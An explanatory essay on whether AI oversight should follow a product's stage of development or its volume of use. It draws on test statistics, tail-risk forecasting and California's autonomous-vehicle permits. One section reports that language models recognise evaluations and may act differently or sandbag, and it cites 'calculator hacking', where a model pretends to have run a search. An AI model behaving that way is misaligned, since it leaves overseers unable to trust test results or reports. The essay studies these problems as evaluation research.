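# Should AI oversight follow the stage of development or the volume of real-world use?

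## Two ways to decide when oversight applies

Regulators of a new technology have to decide when each duty on its makers begins and ends. Under California's first rules for driverless cars, in force from April 2018, these duties depended on the type of permit a company held. A company testing its cars had to report disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. Disengagements are occasions when the automated driving switched off because it had failed or the test driver needed to take over. A company with a deployment permit, which allowed it to charge passengers, did not have to report disengagements for its deployed cars. The state rules did not require it to report crashes either, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), although companies sent crash reports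 anyway and federal rules required them. By September 2025, Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state.

One argument for this arrangement is that a car in testing is less proven than a deployed one, and each mile it drives is probably more dangerous. But far more people encounter deployed cars. Should oversight follow a product's stage of development or how much it is used? The same question applies to medicines and to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

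### Four triggers

A stage-based duty starts, changes or ends when a product passes from one step to the next, such as testing, approval or release. An exposure-based duty starts or grows with the amount of real-world use. Exposure is the amount of contact between a system and the people it could harm, measured in miles, patients, users, queries or hours of operation, depending on the product. California's disengagement reporting rule was purely stage-based, since it covered ten miles driven on a testing permit but not ten million driven on a deployment permit. An exposure-based version might have applied to any fleet driving more than a million miles a year, whatever its permit.

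People often confuse stage of development and volume of use with two other triggers in AI policy, which are capability (what a model is able to do) and training compute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a safety framework that calls for stronger security and tighter release controls when a model crosses a capability threshold. Legislators have mostly preferred to use a compute threshold as a stand-in for capability, so that legal requirements depend on the amount of computation used to train a model.

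In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain that training compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk, but works as a first filter because developers can measure it easily and forecast it early. They consider capability a better proxy and would use it, rather than compute, to trigger safety measures. Directly estimating the likelihood and severity of harm would be best in theory, but nobody can yet do so reliably enough.

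Existing compute thresholds don't depend on how much a model is used, which is a weakness if oversight should reflect real-world use. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the regimes that use these thresholds and finds that every one attaches its duties to training rather than inference, which is running a finished model to answer queries. A model that answers a thousand queries a day and one that answers a billion fall on the same side of a threshold if their training runs were the same size. The amount of compute used in inference also affects capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, partly because it did more computation while answering. It would almost certainly have fallen below the compute threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed that same month.

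That example comes from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which argues for replacing compute with the remaining trigger, the size of the developer. Its sample statute covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The paper points out that some serious dangers do not come from any one model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or an employee sabotaging the company's own safety systems. Companies also change more slowly than models, so the law would need fewer updates.

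Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) are more skeptical of using developer size in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. Small companies can build highly influential models (their example is DeepSeek, in China), while a threshold based on something like head count would also cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do, solves the second problem, but not the first if a capable model can be built on a modest budget.

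Neither capability nor developer size measures exposure. A very capable model may have no users outside the company that built it, and a rich company may release a product that few people use.

### Rate, exposure and severity

The argument for counting use rests on a piece of arithmetic:

expected harm = event rate × exposure × severity per event

The event rate is the number of harmful events divided by the exposure in which they occurred. Road-safety researchers have long used this formula. In *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, Nilsson (2004) expresses the expected number of people injured as the product of exposure, accidents per unit of exposure, and injuries per accident.

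In a hypothetical example, System A is a risky AI system with few users, and System B is a very popular one that is a hundred times safer per hour.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Hours per user per year | 100 | 100 |
| Exposure per year | 100,000 hours | 1 billion hours |
| Event rate | 1 per 10,000 hours | 1 per 1 million hours |
| Expected events per year | 10 | 1,000 |
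| Expected harm at $10,000 per event | $100,000 | $10 million |

B is the better choice for personal use, since a user can expect a harmful event about once in ten thousand years with B and about once in a hundred years with A. But an official responsible for the whole population would see a hundred times as much harm from B as from A.

The same thing can happen to a single product as it spreads. If B's makers halve the event rate next year while use triples, expected events rise from 1,000 to 1,500, even though the product is better. Total harm rises whenever exposure grows by a larger factor than the combined cut in event rate and severity.

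Early motoring went roughly like this. In FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), a table from the US Federal Highway Administration, deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles fell from 36.00 in 1900 to 27.26 in 1906. Over those six years Americans went from driving 100 million miles a year to driving 1.24 billion, and annual deaths rose from 36 to 338. (The improvement did not last, either: in 1907 the rate jumped to 40.35 and 581 people died.)

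Many existing safety standards limit the rate of failures but not the total number. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation standard, under which the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At the same failure rate, ten times as much flying means ten times as many expected failures, even if every aircraft complies with the standard.

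A less popular system can deserve more attention than a popular one. If a harmful event in System A cost $10 million instead of $10,000, A's thousand users would account for $100 million of expected harm a year, ten times B's total. For some AI risks, the dispute is entirely about severity, so counting users does little to resolve it.

A rising total isn't necessarily a reason to restrict a product either. Suppose B's users would otherwise have relied on an older tool that harms someone once per 100,000 hours. Over a billion hours, that tool would have caused 10,000 harmful events, so B has prevented 9,000 of them. Benefits also grow with use. High exposure therefore seems a better reason to monitor a product closely than to hold it back, because an unnoticed fault is repeated across a billion hours and fixing it does correspondingly more good.

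The three factors can also change together. Nilsson warns that a change in the flow of traffic can change the risk of an accident. Something similar seems likely for AI, because the ten-millionth user may well be less expert than the thousandth and may ask for things that no tester thought to try. A developer who has measured an event rate at one scale can therefore only guess the rate at the next.

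### The duties themselves

"Oversight" covers several different obligations, and nearly all of them could follow either trigger. The examples in this table are invented.

| Duty | Tied to stage | Tied to exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Approval before the first public sale | Approval before a fleet grows past 1,000 cars |
| Reports | A log of failures during testing | Incident reports, more frequent above a set number of users |
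| Monitoring | Close observation of people in a trial | A sample of live use that grows with the number of queries |
| Audit | One outside inspection before release | A fresh inspection each time use doubles |
| Power to restrict or withdraw | Refusal or loss of a permit | A cap on users while a fault persists |

A gate is a point that a product may not pass until its maker meets set conditions. A regulator could place a gate at a level of use instead of a stage of development, as in the table's first row. The regulatory actions in the last row vary widely in severity. Under California's 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. Since April 2026, it has also been able to reduce a company's fleet, hours or area of operation.

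Incident reports scale with use even if the law never mentions use, because the expected number of reports is the event rate times the exposure. Bommasani and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a company has to report only when something has gone wrong. They also suggest that a developer could be excused from mandatory reports if it has tested enough before release and published a summary. That would bring back the 2018 pattern, in which work done before release removes the need to report afterwards. The exemption is fair only if testing would have found whatever the reports would have contained, which is doubtful for a product that people will use in ways its makers did not foresee.

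A regime can use different triggers for different duties, and there are practical reasons why it should. The most important is what Bommasani and colleagues call determination time, the point at which a trigger can be assessed. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but it gets evaluation results only once the model exists and learns the model's effect on the public only after release. So a law cannot sensibly use user numbers to trigger rules on the choice of training data, because the developer makes that choice long before anyone can count the users. Compute is a poor trigger for a duty to investigate complaints because, although it is known early enough, it has little to do with how many complaints there will be.

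Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a metric based on the rule's purpose, using evaluation results if the worry is misuse of a dangerous capability and some measure of downstream impact if the worry is large-scale harm from wide adoption. They add that outsiders can check some quantities much more easily than others, and that a threshold only the company can verify encourages companies to decide that they fall below it. Any metric will become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that went wrong, and recommends that any threshold in law be open to change.

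### The Collingridge dilemma

The choice between stage and exposure reflects an older problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what to change, or to justify changing anything. By the time the effects are plain, control is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge on the first half of the problem: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

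Collingridge used the car as an illustration. In 1908 the United States had 198,400 registered motor vehicles, and it would have been easy to change their design or the rules for using them. People already knew about road deaths but could not foresee what exhaust fumes would do to the air of large cities. By the time they could see the effect, industries, suburbs and daily habits all depended on the car.

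Both sides of this question can cite the Collingridge dilemma, though advocates usually cite only the half that supports their position. If control is easiest early, regulators should act before release, while no customers or businesses rely on the product and its maker can still redesign it. This favours strict gates. But if knowledge comes from use, a regulator who stops collecting information at release stops at about the time useful information begins to arrive. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely, which favours duties that grow with exposure.

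The dilemma is also weaker in practice than in its starkest form. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that industrial countries managed many technological risks rather well. A new technology often does its damage through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, so regulators can understand the risk before they understand the technology itself. Control also tends to catch up as use grows. Advocates of regulation often lose at first, but more use, such as more vehicle-miles driven, makes it easier to show that the harm warrants action. Industrial countries had millions of polluting cars on the road before they cleaned them up. This is a form of exposure-based oversight, though it came about through political pressure and not by design.

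According to the article, that success depends on an environment that can absorb the damage in the meantime without sudden collapse or irreversible loss. Nuclear power and civil aviation could not rely on that. Their engineers built in several layers of redundancy in advance, and a fairly small number of competent operators ran the systems. The article's hard cases include technologies with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities, a description that fits general-purpose AI uncomfortably well. Catching up may be good enough for AI harms that build up gradually and can be corrected, but not for a harm that happens once and is permanent.

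According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge's response to the dilemma was to keep several technical options open, continue scrutinising technologies even after society has come to depend on them, and prefer decisions with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken. This suggests using gates to preserve the ability to correct mistakes, which has little to do with predicting harm. Before release, a regulator can require the maker to show that it will still be able to withdraw the product, for instance by releasing it in steps or by keeping an older version ready to take over. Without that ability, the regulator can learn of problems from later reports but has no means of acting on them. When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, nobody can recall the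 copies, so any control has to come before publication.

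## What testing can show before wide use

A gate is only as good as the evidence a developer can bring to it, and before release most of that evidence comes from testing. A company drives its cars for some distance, gives a drug to some patients or sends a model some prompts, and counts how often something goes wrong. How much a count of zero proves depends on the size of the test, and for the rarest harms no affordable test is large enough to show that the product is safe.

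### The rule of three

Suppose that a harmful event has probability p in each trial, where a trial is one mile, one patient or one prompt, and that the trials are independent. A single trial passes without an event with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one event is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

A fault that affects one prompt in 100,000 has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 prompts. But in a service that handles a billion prompts a day, it will occur about 10,000 times daily.

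If each of n queries has probability p of producing a harmful output, the expected number of harmful outputs is n × p. This is close to the chance of at least one only when n × p is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have none and others have several. Over five days, the chance is more than 99%.

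The same formula can turn a clean test into a limit on the event rate. If n trials produced no events, we can look for the largest p at which that much luck would still occur 5% of the time, by setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on an event's rate is about 3/n after n trials without the event. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some of those surgeons were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations.

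The table applies the rule to three tests that had no failures, then multiplies each bound by a plausible amount of later use. California's permit rules set minimum test mileages about the size of the one in the first row. The figure of 60 million miles assumes a year of five-mile trips at a million trips a month, roughly the number Waymo provided in the state in 2025.

| Clean test | Upper bound on event rate | Later use | Events the bound allows |
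|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 miles | 1 per 16,667 miles | 60 million miles a year | 3,600 a year |
| 1,500 patients | 1 in 500 patients | 1 million patients | 2,000 |
| 10,000 prompts | 1 in 3,333 prompts | 1 billion prompts a day | 300,000 a day |

The last column is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. Drug regulation provides an example of treating such a limit as an estimate. Some side effects come to light only after a medicine goes on sale, and regulatory guidance tells companies to estimate their frequency with the rule of three, not the rate of spontaneous reports. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make a side effect look more common than it is. The upper limit is also higher for any subgroup. If 150 of the 1,500 patients were over 75, the trial has only shown that the risk to people of that age is below about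 1 in 50.

Still, a test with no failures only puts a ceiling on the failure rate. To lower that ceiling to one expected failure, the test would have to be three times as large as the use that follows, because 3/n times the later use must be no more than one. A service with a billion prompts a day would need three billion test prompts for each day of operation, which no pre-release review could require.

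### How far a car would have to drive

The best-known application of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from RAND, an American research organisation. It examined whether test-driving could demonstrate that autonomous vehicles are reliable. Its benchmark was the US road death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the 2013 rate gives the same answer). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

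Most of the assumptions favor the cars. The calculation assumes that the fleet has no fatal crashes, and a single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. It also treats the human rate as fixed and exactly known, but that rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994 and could easily change during a twelve-year test. The human rate includes motorcyclists, who die at about twenty times the overall rate, so leaving them out would make the human record better and the test longer. The confidence level is more open to argument. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components, which would cut the distance to about 64 million miles, but few people would accept that level for deaths.

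Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than putting an upper limit on it. The precision of an estimate depends on the number of events observed, and getting within 20% of the true rate (again with 95% confidence) requires (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars. A pre-release test could hardly involve that many deaths, so it could hardly provide an estimate this precise.

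Suppose a developer's self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers and the developer wants to prove it. After 5 billion miles of driving, a statistical test would have a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles. Detecting a 5% improvement with the same probability would take 215 billion miles.

Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so they need far less driving:

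| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate the rate within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to detect a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A test fleet can produce useful evidence about crashes in months or years, but not about deaths, unless we assume that automated cars have the same ratio of deaths to crashes as human drivers. That assumption is doubtful because automated cars make different mistakes. Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, but warn that even with these it may be impossible to establish safety before public use. They therefore recommend regulation designed from the start to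 be revised as evidence comes in.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The rule of three loses information because it counts both a near miss and an uneventful trial as zero failures. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an evaluator can instead measure how close the model came to failing.

Testing only one answer per request can miss harmful replies. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. One of them, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Most of the requests that had looked safe therefore had a low but nonzero chance of producing a harmful reply.

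*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts failures at volumes that nobody has tested. It uses each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. A few queries usually account for most of the risk, so the aim is to predict how high the highest elicitation probabilities will be in a much larger set of queries than the one tested.

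They start by converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

which is a straight line. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. To forecast the worst query out of n, they find the score at which S equals 1/n and convert it back into a probability.

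For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6 and the worst query has one of 10^−4. Going ten times further into the tail, from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, has shrunk the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line holds, each further tenfold step shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, compared with 0.01% for the worst query in the test.

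The forecast probabilities also give the chance that a whole deployment produces at least one failure, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, treated a small part as the test and a larger part as the deployment, and compared the forecast with the outcome. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the combinations of sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a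 bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but counting failures in a test that found none would have given no estimate.

The method has limits that its inventors acknowledge. The result depends on ten queries, so a slightly different test set can change it. They checked the method only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but a billion queries is a million times larger than a test of a thousand. In most experiments they also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but ignores other ways of giving the same instructions. Angell and colleagues have since reduced this last problem by altering a copy of the model so that harmful answers become common, sampling from the copy, and weighting each answer by how likely the original was to give it. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples,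 but it requires access to the model's internal parameters.

A more serious limit is that the forecast assumes test and deployment queries come from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

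Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a straight-line forecast from test results can fail in two ways. The tail may not be straight, or the deployment may contain a kind of input too rare to have appeared in the test. In the second case, the line describes only the ordinary inputs, and a better extrapolation from them won't help if they carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to fail more predictably. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. It seems less promising for a kind of input that nobody has thought to include in the training.

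### Different users and changing products

These calculations hold only if later use resembles the test. If it doesn't, a larger test makes the results more precise without making them a better guide to later use.

Users word their requests differently from testers even when they want the same thing. Angell and colleagues had a separate model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of harmfully answering a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when the request was plainly paraphrased in one particular way. A tester who tried only the original wording would have concluded that the model was safe on this subject, but a million users will try many wordings.

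*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools connected to the model and the other systems around it. Testers often have to work without those tools and systems. The digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations, replacing the tools that could change a customer's account with fake ones. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), this leaves delays, stored data and side effects in the bank's real systems untested.

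The product also changes. Strictly speaking, a bound of 3/n applies only to the version that ran during those n trials. RAND's imaginary fleet of a hundred cars drives about 22 million miles a year. If its developer updates the software every month, each version drives about 1.8 million miles. That is just enough to show that it crashes no more often than human drivers, but less than half the distance needed to show the same for injuries. Discarding all the earlier miles after every update would be too strict, since most of the software stays the same. But then somebody has to judge how many of those miles still count, which can't be determined from the test data.

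In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations across several releases. For the typical kind, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed between that model and the next, although the largest shifts came with new models. The variation within a deployment may come partly from changes in how people use the model and partly from OpenAI's adjustments after release, such as edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The comparison can't separate the two. Either way, a regime that required new tests only when a company released a new model would miss much of the change.

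### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a drug, a language model can often detect that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, the test no longer measures what happens in deployment. The model might act well because it is being observed, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has consequences. It might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

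To measure how well models can tell tests from real use, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which was which. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three closed model families (from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) the newest scored highest. Newer models have since replaced all of these and, if the trend has continued, are probably better at it. Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, where a model takes actions instead of only answering. They used different transcripts, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable.

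Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on how often models detect tests unprompted, since a model that can't detect a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives a lower bound. Anthropic reported that this rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025.

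A model can also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on models' internal activations could separate test inputs from real conversations in every model examined. The test inputs came from one honesty benchmark and the real ones from a public set of chats, so the classifier may have partly detected differences in style. But Li and colleagues also cite several experiments in which a model's safety-relevant behaviour changed when researchers strengthened or suppressed such internal signals, which is better evidence that recognising a test can distort its result.

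Developers have begun to check whether models notice when they are being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentioned being tested in safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. The rates were similar except in an evaluation of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. As the report cautions, a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

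Models can recognise some tests because the tests are poorly designed. When Williams and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from every group of traditional tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning mostly relied on obvious cues that better design can remove, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. Tests of behaviour in very rare situations are harder to disguise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for occur only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in deployment. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test.

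For ordinary use, developers can get around the problem by building the test from real traffic. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, deleted everything after a chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted the misbehaviour in the new replies and used the result as a forecast. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. On three measures of test recognition, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic, much closer than the traditional tests.

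When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories. Predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers can probably reduce. On average, though, the simulation was no more accurate for GPT-5.4 than assuming that every rate would stay the same, because many rates barely changed.

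Two limits remain even if the engineering improves. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million, so the first formula in this section still applies. The method also needs records of earlier use. A company launching its first product has none, and a model with new abilities may attract uses that the old records don't contain. Outside evaluators usually lack the records too. When Williams and colleagues substituted a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The most realistic test before release therefore depends partly on earlier real-world use, and a developer that collects little data on how people use one model will be worse at testing the next.

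### What testing does well

Even a fairly small test is very good at finding frequent faults. By the rule of three, about 100 trials give a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 3% of cases. Nubank ran batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and according to *Screen Before You Serve* these caught declines in the agents' behaviour, failed calls to tools and a server set up without a necessary component. Customers would have met the same faults within hours of release, so there is no good reason to leave them for post-market surveillance. The argument for requiring tests before release is strongest for frequent faults like these.

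Tests can also establish that a model has a dangerous capability. The rule of three doesn't limit these tests, because one success is enough to show the capability. A model that writes a working cyberattack once under test conditions can write one, whatever the rate in ordinary use. Evaluators can therefore pick the hardest cases and try each many times, but they learn little about frequency this way. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), sampling from a fixed, realistic set of prompts preserves how common each failure is but misses the rare ones, while automated red teaming (a deliberate search for prompts that make a model fail) finds severe failures by moving away from realistic prompts. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the evaluators may not have found the right prompt, or the model may have been sandbagging.

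The third strength of testing is that it can compare a new version with an earlier one, at least for software that can be replayed. A car company can't send two versions of its software through exactly the same traffic, which is one reason RAND's figures for detecting an improvement are so large. An AI developer can give both models the same prompts, so differences between prompts largely cancel out, as do many other sources of error that affect both models equally. Even with the old public chats, Williams and colleagues could tell which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 64% of the time, significantly better than chance. However, a comparison gives only a ratio. If a new model fails half as often as the old one, the developer can estimate how many failures to expect only if it kept counting the old model's failures after release.

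## California's permits for autonomous vehicles

California's DMV issues a separate permit for each of three steps: testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that holds all three can run the same model on the same street under any of them, but its duties depend on which permit it is using.

### The 2014 and 2018 rules

In 2012 the state legislature told the DMV to write safety rules for autonomous vehicles, with or without a driver inside. The first set, in 2014, covered only testing and required a trained driver who could take over at any moment. Autoblog (2014) reported that a company had to register each car and driver, send its drivers on a defensive driving course and take out $5 million of insurance. A one-year permit for 10 vehicles and 20 drivers cost $150. By March 2017, 23 manufacturers were testing on public streets under these rules, according to the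 California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017).

In April 2018 the DMV added the other two permits. A driverless testing permit allowed a company to run cars with nobody in the driver's seat. The company had to certify that the car could drive itself, train the staff who supported it remotely, and tell the DMV the car's operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds and conditions it could handle. A deployment permit allowed the company to charge for rides. According to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, a deployed car had to carry a data recorder, be designed to follow traffic laws, and either meet federal vehicle standards or have an exemption. For most of these conditions, the applicant's own certification was enough, and the rules set no minimum test mileage.

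California attached reporting duties to its testing permits. The California Code of Regulations section *Reporting Collisions* required companies to report, within ten days, any collision in testing that damaged property or hurt someone. Another section, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, tied the yearly disengagement reports to the two testing permits. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected in 2018, arguing that both kinds of report let people outside the industry see how well the cars were working and that companies should have to disclose the same information after deployment.

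The gap in reporting was smaller than the DMV's rules alone suggest. A robotaxi company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers and has required quarterly reports on trips and miles. Companies also kept reporting crashes after deployment, both under a 2021 federal order and voluntarily to the DMV. The DMV knew much less about cars that froze in traffic without hitting anything. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV learned of those incidents only from social media and the news.

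### How much driving each permit covers

Thirty-six companies now hold a permit to test with a driver, but only three have ever received a permit to deploy driverless cars. In the year to November 30, 2025, permit holders drove just over 9 million test miles in California, 4.19 million of them driverless. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between the start of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

The State Assembly's total for Waymo covers 33 months instead of twelve, and passengers were on board for only 32.3 million of the miles. The other 29.2 million presumably include drives to pick people up. They may also include some testing, since the Assembly's paper does not split the total by permit.

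Waymo drove an average of about 22 million miles a year over the 33 months, 12 million of them with passengers. The passenger miles alone exceed the whole industry's test mileage in a year. Waymo's recent mileage was probably above its 33-month average because the service was growing, so by 2025 the disengagement rule probably covered less than a third of the autonomous driving in the state.

### Cruise in 2023

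San Francisco officials were complaining about driverless cars well before the accident that made Cruise notorious. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service throughout the city. It cited 911 calls about cars that had driven erratically or blocked traffic, in unplanned stops that lasted from minutes to hours. It thought the calls covered only a fraction of the incidents, because most came late at night, when few people were around to notice a stalled car, and because many people would not think to call 911 about one.

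In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to offer a commercial service around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and been in a collision with a fire truck. The DMV's only formal tool was to suspend or revoke the company's permits. It didn't want to go that far, so it negotiated, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

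On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked the person into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise later faced claims that it had misrepresented the crash by pausing its video before the dragging began. The DMV then withdrew the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing, which the State Assembly calls a revocation in one place and a suspension in another. Cruise never regained the permits. General Motors stopped funding the company, and in February 2025 Cruise announced that its robotaxi service would not return.

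Halving a fleet halves exposure, so it should roughly halve the expected number of incidents, but it doesn't reduce the number of incidents per mile or their severity. Severity was the problem in October, when a human driver caused the first collision and the Cruise car then made the outcome worse. Cutting the fleet is useful while a company looks for a fault, but the company still has to find it. The case also shows how much a regulator depends on the company for evidence. A reporting duty is of little use, whatever triggers it, if the company's report leaves out the worst part of the incident.

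The State Assembly counts only one other DMV action against a manufacturer. In October 2021, a Pony.AI test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit. Federal investigators found that small rounding errors could make the software miscalculate the car's location and shut down. Pony.AI recalled three vehicles, and the investigators accepted its repair. Cruise had kept its permits through a series of incidents, so Pony.AI seems to have been treated more harshly despite having far fewer cars on the road. However, a fault that sends a car into a divider is arguably worse than one that leaves it stuck at an intersection.

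### The blackout of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the cars leave the streets. The cars finished their trips and returned to their depot, and Waymo has since updated them to handle dark signals better.

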